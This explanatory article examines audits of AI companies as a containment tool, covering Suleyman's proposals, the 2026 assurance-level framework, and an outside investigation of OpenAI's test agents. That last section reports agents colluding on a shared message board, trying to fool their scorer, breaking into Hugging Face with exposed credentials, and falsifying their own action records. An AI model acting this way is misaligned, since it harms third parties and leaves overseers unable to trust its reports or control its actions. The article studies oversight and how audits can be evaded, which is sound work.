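# Auditing AI companies and states as a means of containment: what audits can verify and where they fail

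## What an audit is and why it was proposed as a means of containment

Auditing AI companies and states is one of several proposals for keeping a powerful technology under human control. In an audit, outsiders examine the internal records and systems of a company or government department, talk to its staff, and report whether what it has said about its work is true. Accountants have done this with company books since the nineteenth century. *The Coming Wave* (2023) made audits part of a plan for controlling AI as a whole. The book presents Mustafa Suleyman's argument, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher, helped him write it. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, so his own company would have to let the auditors in.

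### Suleyman's argument

*Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) starts from the historical claim that useful technologies spread and their makers lose control of what other people do with them. Europe, for example, had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Suleyman counts nuclear weapons as a "very partial and uneasy" exception, given the accidents and the states still trying to build them. He expects AI to spread as the press did, but faster.

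Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. The book's glossary gives almost the same definition but adds "monitor" at the start. Audits are a way to monitor. Auditors can report what a company is doing, but somebody else has to control, limit or close down the technology.

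He does not have a sealed box in mind, except perhaps for things like engineered pathogens. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, prefers the picture of guardrails at many levels, technical, social and legal. Law is one level and he thinks it essential, but he doubts that it is enough: it does not stop determined bad actors or accidents, and it does not remove the money to be made or the rivalry between states. (He has since used the word more narrowly. In January 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he set containment, meaning enforceable limits on what an AI system can do, apart from alignment, meaning that the system acts in humanity's interests. The wider sense of 2023 covers companies and governments as well as machines, and it is the one that matters for audits.)

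The book's final chapter offers ten steps, which Heuer (2024) lists in *AI and society* alongside an interview with Suleyman. The first is a research programme on technical safety on the scale of the Apollo programme. The second is audits, and the third is using bottlenecks in the chip supply to slow development and buy time. The fourth and fifth would involve critics in building the technology and give companies aims besides profit. In the sixth and seventh, governments would learn enough about AI to regulate it and then agree treaties on the most dangerous capabilities. The eighth is a habit among developers of sharing their failures, and the ninth is a mass movement that demands all this. The tenth, according to *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of the book by Mitcham and Fuchs, is coherence, which means that the other nine have to work together.

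Auditing is the second step because the first produces safeguards that need checking. The book argues, in a line that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, that safety measures are unlikely to achieve much "if you can't verify that they are working as intended". Until an outsider can verify a safeguard, everyone else has only the developer's word that it works. Auditing also depends on the first step, because if engineers do not know how to stop a model from helping with a weapon, an auditor can report the failure but cannot fix it. That first step is far from finished. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, admits that nobody he has met, developer or safety researcher, has a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are.

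Three years later, the idea has spread well beyond one book. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) describes auditors as an emerging part of plans to rein in the most capable AI, but warns that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

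### Audits and their neighbours

In an audit, an independent party checks claims or conduct against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Much of what people call auditing in AI is closely related but doesn't meet this definition.

An evaluation measures what a system does. For example, a laboratory might ask its model a few hundred questions about dangerous pathogens and record how many it answers usefully. The laboratory can do this alone, without having claimed anything about the model. The result becomes audit evidence when an outsider uses it to check a claim, such as "our model gives no real help with this", against a standard for what counts as real help.

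An inspection is a visit to look at a place or an object. It is one way to gather evidence for an audit, which may include many inspections or none. Nuclear inspectors audit in the full sense, because they compare what a country has declared with what they find there.

Certification comes after the checking, when an authority states, often with legal effect, that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Suleyman's example of successful containment, aircraft licensing, is a form of certification. He told the news site Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, that aircraft are "unbelievably safe" because of "an extremely strict licensing regime". The audit is only the part of that licensing that establishes whether the aircraft is as the manufacturer describes it.

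Regulation means binding rules. These can set the standard a company is audited against, require it to give auditors access, and set penalties for violations. Regulators often need auditors to find out whether the company is following the rules.

### From the claim to the person who can act

Every audit needs six things: a claim, a standard, access, evidence, a conclusion, and someone able to act on it. One of Suleyman's proposals illustrates how they connect. In a 2023 interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked him which of the AI companies' voluntary commitments should become law. "Number one would be scale audits," he answered. "What size is your latest model?"

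Suppose a company replies with a figure for compute, the processing it used to train the model. That figure is the claim. The standard has to settle what the figure includes, such as failed training runs or the extra training a model gets after its main run, because otherwise two honest people could arrive at very different totals for the same model. Access here would mean the data centre's usage logs and the engineers who can explain them. For evidence, the auditor might compare the logs with the electricity bills and the number of chips in the building. In the conclusion, the auditor states that the figure is right, that it is wrong, or that they cannot tell, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. A 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies grades this confidence in levels.

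Access is usually the part of an audit that companies resist, sometimes for good reasons. Suleyman told Wiblin that he had doubts about letting academics do the checking, since a doctoral student who has seen one laboratory's secrets may well take a job at a competitor. He leaned towards the security firms that companies already hire to attack their own networks. Those firms have a commercial reason to keep quiet about what they see, but could still "make independent public statements about compliance with various standards or not". He did not discuss whether they would also have a commercial reason to please the companies they audit.

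The sixth and last link is someone with the power to act on what the auditor finds, without which an audit restrains nobody. Suppose the auditor finds that the model is twice as large as the company declared. The finding may change what happens next if a regulator can block the release, the board can overrule the chief executive, or an insurer can withdraw its cover. If nobody can do any of these things, the company carries on despite the finding.

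Publishing a bad audit result can embarrass a company, but embarrassment works through people who act on it, such as customers who leave or legislators who hold hearings. Publication is sometimes enough to prompt them, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Likewise, the prospect of an audit improves a company's behavior in advance only if the company expects a bad result to have consequences.

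Suleyman spent a decade trying to bring in outside oversight, and his general verdict was "Naturally, power doesn't want that." He told Wiblin about an ethics board of nine independent members that he and colleagues spent two years setting up at Google, DeepMind's owner. The members had no legal power to block a technology or to investigate beyond their remit, and they depended on what the company chose to show them. He still thought the board was a significant first step. It fell apart within about a week of its announcement, over the appointment of a conservative member, so nobody learned what it could have done.

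Preventing dangerous AI development is even harder across borders. Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the ten steps naive and ask whether any nation or international body could both detect and prevent such development elsewhere. Audits could at best help detect it.

### The second warehouse

An audit can check a declaration for correctness and completeness. The declaration is correct if what the auditee (the company or government under audit) declared is true, and complete if the auditee declared everything it should have. It is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

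For example, a wholesaler tells its bank that it has 3,000 boxes of goods in its warehouse. An auditor picks lines from the stock list and finds the boxes on the shelves. She then picks boxes from the shelves and looks for them on the list, in case the firm left some off. The list passes both tests, but neither could have revealed a second warehouse across town, because both began from the building the firm told her about.

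To find the second warehouse, she needs evidence that does not come from the list. If the firm began the year with 2,000 boxes, bought 10,000 and sold 8,000, it should have 4,000 left. If she counts only 3,000 on the shelves, the other 1,000 may have been stolen, sold off the books or moved to the second warehouse. This check works only if the purchase figure comes from the suppliers, because a firm that hides a warehouse can also hide invoices.

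Whether the correctness or the completeness of a declaration matters more depends on how the auditee is tempted to mislead. A firm that wants a loan is tempted to overstate its stock, and a check on correctness catches that. A company or state with a dangerous project is tempted to leave things out, so completeness usually matters more for containment. It is also harder to verify. An auditor with enough time can check every item on a list, but can't search every place where something undeclared might be, so an auditor who finds nothing may only have looked in the wrong places.

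Chips are the easy part of AI to audit because they are physical objects. Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection AI, the company he then ran, had 6,000 H100s (Nvidia's AI chips of the time) in operation. A visitor could have checked that. The visit would not have shown whether the company was renting more chips elsewhere (there is no reason to think it was hiding any), but comparing the count with the manufacturer's sales records might have. A trained model is very hard to audit for completeness because it is a file, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so no shortfall appears in the accounts. Any technology becomes harder to audit in this way as it moves "away from atoms toward bits". Suleyman asks whether a technology is making that move because he thinks it also makes the technology harder to contain.

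### How many records are enough

Auditors rarely read everything, even within the first warehouse. They take a sample, and they can calculate exactly how much evidence a clean result provides.

Imagine a company that claims its staff review every request its model flags as dangerous, and that keeps a record of each one. A violation is a record with no review. Let f be the fraction of records that are violations. One record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation needs that second probability to be no more than 5%:

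(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, and so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the records are violations, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 records. If 0.1% are violations, she needs 2,995. The required sample is roughly 3 divided by f, so it grows about tenfold when violations are ten times rarer. The size of the archive hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. In a small archive, she needs somewhat fewer records because she does not draw the same one twice. With 10 violations among 1,000 records, for example, 258 are enough.

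If violations made up 1% or more of the records, a sample of 299 would include one at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that a company with a clean sample is 95% certain to be innocent, and rarer violations could easily be present. If the archive contains a single violation, the chance of finding it equals the share of the archive that the auditor reads, so a 95% chance requires reading 95% of it. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting repeated violations than single events, which is a problem for containment, where the only concern may be a single event.

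The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation she examines. If she recognises only half of them, the effective rate drops from 1% to 0.5% and the required sample grows from 299 to 598.

The larger assumption is that the records are complete and unaltered, and that the auditor chooses which ones to check. Suppose there are 100,000 records with 1,000 violations among them, and the company deletes 900 of the violations before the auditor arrives. Her sample of 299 records now has about a 26% chance of containing a violation, though she still believes the chance is 95%. If the company had deleted all 1,000, or filled in the missing reviews the night before, no sample, however large, would reveal them. And if the company picks the records itself, the formula does not apply, because it assumes random draws. The calculation covers only the records the auditor is given, so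 a larger sample of them cannot show what the company removed.

So a report that an auditor "found no violations" could mean a great deal or almost nothing. To tell which, it helps to ask which claim the auditor checked, what access the auditor had, what the audit established, and what it missed and why. These questions apply to governments as much as to companies.

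## The 2026 proposal for independent audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses how much access auditors of frontier AI developers need and how much confidence that access justifies. It defines frontier developers as companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. It proposes that outsiders with non-public access verify these companies' safety and security claims and measure their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper has 48 authors, who did not all have to agree with every part of it.

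Miles Brundage, the lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes him saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched alongside the paper. It aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. Its staff work on standards and auditing tools, and look for ways to give companies a reason to hire auditors, for example through insurers or government purchasing. AVERI does not plan to become an audit firm, although Brundage mentions some pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

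At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The donors include the charitable funder Coefficient Giving and a specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, and Brundage writes that none provides a majority of the funding. AVERI accepts API credits (free use of a company's models) from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. Five companies have offered credits, including Anthropic and OpenAI. AVERI has, however, taken donations from frontier developers' current and former employees below executive level. Some of the paper's other authors also have an interest in its success because they work for the AI Underwriting Company or for groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate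 frontier models and could expect more work if audits became normal.

### Why the auditor looks at the whole company

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only the same access as ordinary customers, and they mostly tested models. Brundage and colleagues argue that even a correct finding about a model can mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error.

Suppose an auditor spends a week asking a company's released chatbot for help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. Her finding is correct, but part of the protection comes from filters that the company runs around the model. The model is a file on a server, and if the server has weak security, a thief can copy the file and run it without the filters. No test of the released chatbot could have revealed that weakness. According to the paper, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier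 developers.

An audit can also fail in less dramatic ways. A company usually runs many models at once, and one that only its staff use may have broader permissions than the public version. A filter may be looser a month after the auditor checked it. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when it is built into software that splits the task into many small steps.

The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk. People may misuse AI deliberately, for instance to build weapons. Systems may do harm that nobody intended, such as deleting critical files. Outsiders or insiders may steal or sabotage models and data. People may also be harmed by their interactions with AI, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every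 incident that involved frontier AI and caused very serious harm, but this cannot show that it covers new kinds of harm. Brundage and colleagues leave out slower changes, such as people losing the skills they hand over to AI, because they want risks that an auditor can trace to a company's own decisions.

To assess these risks, the auditor examines the digital systems (including the models and their safeguards), the computing hardware, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. In the theft example, she would check the access controls on the server, who can enter the building, and whether anybody is responsible for noticing a break-in. She can also check the three components against one another. If the hardware records show a month of heavy use that nobody can explain, there may be a model that the staff have not mentioned.

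### Four levels of assurance

The same finding deserves more confidence after a year inside a company than after a week of testing, so the paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness at the first two levels, and they also look for deliberate deception at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

A company might claim, for example, that it uses no model internally that is more capable than the one it has released. This matters because outsiders cannot test a model they do not know about. The claim is about completeness, so a single hidden model that is more capable would make it false. "More capable" could mean a higher score on a fixed set of tests, but the company and the auditor would still have to decide whether the released model counts as a different one when staff give it extra tools.

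AAL-1, or limited assurance, is a check of one system that takes a few weeks to a few months. Brundage and colleagues guess that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and switch its filters on and off. She relies on the company for everything else, such as an organisation chart, interviews with key staff and signed statements about how it trained the model. She can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and basic failures of the safeguards, but not what the company conceals. She could report only that the company has denied having the internal model and that she saw nothing to contradict the denial. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among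 the first examples.

An AAL-2 audit (moderate assurance) takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor sees part of the model's internal workings, samples of the training logs, records of how the company allocated its compute, and the paperwork behind its release decisions. She repeats some of the company's tests to check the reported results. She also looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and confirms that the model she examined is the one customers get. The audit can expose sloppiness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but only where she looks. She has to assume that her samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her.

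At AAL-2, an auditor could report that she found no sign of a more capable internal model in the records she sampled or in her interviews with staff. If a team had trained one and kept it out of the records, she would be in the same position as an auditor who samples an archive after the company has removed the violations. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies and AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer.

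At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditors stay for years and may examine any model, process or decision. They follow training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay them. They also use compute accounting, which compares the computing time available on the company's chips with the work on record to look for hidden use. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for a 30-day month, which makes 72 million chip-hours. If the auditors can use the logs to match 97% of those hours to work they have seen, 2.16 million remain unexplained. A hidden training run on those chips that month could therefore have used no more computing time than 3,000 of them running all month.

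The auditors could then report that the company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That rules out a more capable model that needed such a run. The company could still have improved an existing model with a smaller run, or used chips the auditors don't know about. The auditors also have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

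AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to convince that sceptic. The paper's example is the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously and make unannounced inspections. They would take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Other specialists would try to defeat the monitoring. The auditors could then say that no more capable model was in use, even if the company was willing to try hard to hide one. They would still have to trust that nobody had invented a completely new way to cheat and that the cryptography protecting the logs had no undiscovered flaw. An audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year.

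### What is missing for AAL-3 and AAL-4

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but said both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

The hardest part of an audit is confirming that a company has disclosed everything relevant. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick or turn off a safeguard in a moment, and either act may leave little trace. Compute accounting helps with large training runs, but a company could still attribute the chip-hours it spent on a secret model to a declared one. To rule this out, auditors need proof-of-training methods, which would show that a particular model came from a particular amount of computing.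 No such method yet works at the scale of frontier models.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because auditors often need to see information that competitors or spies would like to steal. A company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, to prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but this still takes too much computing power to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

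The auditors would also need to confirm that nothing has changed since their last inspection. Researchers are developing ways to detect changes to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its answers alone, but they have done little work on detecting other changes, such as new instructions or filters. A simpler method is to station auditors inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a trial of this with six METR researchers in October 2026.

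### Conclusions that expire

An AI company can change its product overnight, so an audit report may be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state, for each conclusion, the conditions it rests on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would automatically carry a warning or drop to a lower level until the auditor completed the new review.

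The auditor would check more often on things that change faster. She would examine governance and security culture in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as the model's responses and the settings around it, and alert her when they moved outside the limits she had approved.

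This is necessary because a claim such as the one about internal models may be true when the audit ends and false a week later, when the next training run finishes. A sensible validity condition would be that the company has completed no further run above the agreed size. The auditor would then have to know when such a run finishes. At AAL-3 her own monitoring should detect it, but at AAL-1 she would depend on the company to tell her. A company that was hiding a model would be unlikely to report a run that cancelled its certificate.

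There is also no agreement on how much a system can change before its certificate lapses. If every minor update cancels the certificate, it will almost never be valid, but if only major releases do, a series of small updates could leave the auditor vouching for a system very different from the one audited. Accountants have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but AI auditors have not yet developed comparable thresholds for changes.

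### Objections and replies

Frontier AI has few standards to audit against. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected that a bill requiring audits had no defined methodology, no standards for what to assess and no way to certify auditors. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has written criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. An Illinois law nevertheless refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* notes that auditors still have to strengthen their methods to meet those standards. In October 2026 California was awaiting expert advice on whether to define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

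The proposal is to begin with existing laws, industry practice and the companies' own policies, and to build the rest over time. AEF-1 is a first standard for the independence, access and reporting of AI evaluators. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a far more detailed "gold standard". He and his co-authors also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. In the meantime, a company can pass an audit by keeping promises that are too weak, because most existing laws require it to have a safety policy but demand little of the policy's contents. The co-authors disagree about whether governments should step in. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, co-author Dean Ball opposed imposing safety standards at that time because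 he doubted that policymakers could design them.

There are also too few auditors. The work requires knowledge of both AI and governance, and people who have it often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. In his interview with Kahn, Brundage proposes assembling "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. The paper also proposes accreditation and training for academics, including graduate students, whom Suleyman was reluctant to trust with a laboratory's secrets. These measures could work for AAL-1 and perhaps AAL-2. The shortage will be worst at AAL-4, where the need for assurance is greatest, because that level requires several separate teams, possibly with security clearances.

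Brundage and colleagues warn of box-ticking. If passing depends on a fixed checklist, companies will work on the checklist and not on the risk behind it. Standards also take years to revise, while AI changes within months. The proposal would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests, keep them from the company and write down in advance what counts as a failure. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues admit that this freedom lets a company look for a lenient auditor. The oversight body that would have to prevent this does not exist yet.

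Audits could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors who compete for business will put speed and cost before safety. He cites credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to packages of risky loans before the 2008 crash because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. He is criticising a related plan by Fathom, a nonprofit that also funds AVERI, which would give developers some protection from lawsuits if a licensed private body certified them. Brundage and colleagues share part of his concern, and warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

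The proposal guards against false comfort mainly by requiring every report to state its assurance level. This will help insurers and regulators who know what the levels mean, but it will do less for someone who reads in a headline that independent auditors found no evidence of danger and never learns that auditors at AAL-1 take much of the company's account on trust. Calling AAL-1 an audit makes this misunderstanding more likely.

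An audit finding may change nothing even if it is well understood. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues agree that audits cannot replace regulation. They hope insurers, large customers and government buyers will also penalise companies that do badly, but acknowledge that some developers have few customers to lose.

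David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. He also denied that METR is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). For conflicts of interest in general, the paper proposes disclosure, limits on auditors' financial stakes, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

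Sacks has a point about the science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about situations outside it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. The paper does not answer Sacks directly, but it says auditors should make sure that a test measures what it is meant to measure, resembles real use and gives results that others can reproduce. Many current tests do not meet these requirements.

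The rest of an audit is not "pseudoscience", because it compares records with conduct and does not require predicting what a model will do. For example, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own release procedure, or whether its logs account for its chips. Sacks himself told CBS News that developers are responsible for making their products safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). If so, someone still has to check whether they have done it.

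## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, joined on contract by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. The three published what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

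### The attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. In each problem, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to extract a hidden string of data, called the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the problems are impossible. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents downloaded software through the same internal server, and on 8 July some discovered they could leave messages for each other on it.

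Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the problem. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would also check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn more about the scorer.

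Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. Six of the seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misconduct.

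The investigation's scope also excluded earlier incidents, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators could not examine the safeguards that had failed, OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, or the compromise of the company's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits and spent about $400,000 of them on the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The main evidence about motive was the reasoning that agents write out as they work. The investigators included more than 100 excerpts of it in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the published version. In return, the investigators could state at the top of that version whether OpenAI had made any important redactions they were not allowed to mention,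 and they wrote that it had not.

This audit was unusual because there was no agreed standard and the investigators did not check OpenAI's own account. OpenAI published that account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it. According to the report, CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged, helped validate its key findings. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the outside investigation would reach AAL-1 at most, because the investigators depended on OpenAI for data and had to take several of its statements on trust.

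### How much of the activity the investigators saw

The investigators received about 80 transcripts on arrival, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, along with part of the message board. They asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the board. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and reassembling them produced more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and it was unclear how much the search had missed.

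If the transcripts were complete, they would include the author of every message on the board. To test this, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for each one's author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

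By then the investigators had written in their draft that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit to address this. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the actions that produced them and probably identified the author of six more.

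This check is like an auditor picking boxes from warehouse shelves and looking for them on the inventory list. The result is strong because, if agents missing from the transcripts had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs less than 4% of the time. The investigators estimated that they saw a smaller share of the overall activity, a little over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

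However, the test could not reveal agents that never used the board. The investigators knew that some communication had taken place elsewhere and judged from the transcripts that it was a small part of the total. Outsiders may have found a second site that the agents used in the weeks before the period the investigators examined. Inc. Russia reports that four independent researchers used a language model to guess where escaped agents might go, and found an obscure German wiki. Agents there, many with OpenAI in their names, had been swapping hints and answers to tests. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, four days before the start of the period that OpenAI set for METR. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were its own.

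### What the investigation added

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. At least one agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

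In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype carried out the attack. At the Black Hat security conference in August, it described the message boards and the damage to its own systems. According to Cotra's account in Platformer, the outside investigators found more agents and more message boards than anyone had reported. They also found that some agents had given up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, and that agents had falsified records of their actions. OpenAI's report covers a longer period, but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes it for including almost none of the agents' reasoning in their own words.

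Both reports attribute the agents' cheating to the impossible problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents spent considerably more time discussing the hardest problems. The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own analysis.

Wijk and colleagues thought that most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer, whereas The Decoder had reported earlier, from the July disclosures, that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators' main figures come from an AI system that sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It ranked the scorer first for about 60 and the solutions or records first for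 about 30. The investigators had no time to check these results in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' main motive was probably to find out how the scorer worked, but many were also looking for answers. Locking away the answers will not stop an agent that is trying to learn how it is scored. It is less clear how such agents would behave in ordinary work, since these agents knew they were being tested.

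### Records the agents had altered

The agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Their reasoning around those entries suggests that they were trying to fool the scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified entries. They found them only on their third visit, two weeks after the investigation was originally due to end. They then designed a search specifically for falsified entries, but it also missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

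More skilful falsification would be harder to detect. The investigators argue that crude experiments are a long way from an alteration that leaves no trace, and that they would have expected to find some attempts in between. This is a good argument about agents that developed their methods in the open and shared them on a board, but it would be weaker if the agents had already known how to falsify without leaving a trace when they arrived.

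The copy of the message board may also have been incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thought the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators' transcripts ended on 13 July, before the days when deletion would have been easiest.

OpenAI attested that it had handed over the transcripts unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. The records were still partly false because the agents under investigation could interfere with what went into them. Auditors usually worry that the company will tamper with the records, but they will also need some assurance that the agents could not do so. That depends on the company's technical systems as much as on its honesty.

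### AI systems as investigators

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

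It made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have overstated its seriousness, since the other agents had approved the plan. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

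The investigators could check some of their work against known answers. For example, the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had the AI help reconstruct them, then asked OpenAI for the true times in 20 cases. Their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. No such check exists for judgements about what an agent wanted, and the account of motives depends on thousands of those judgements.

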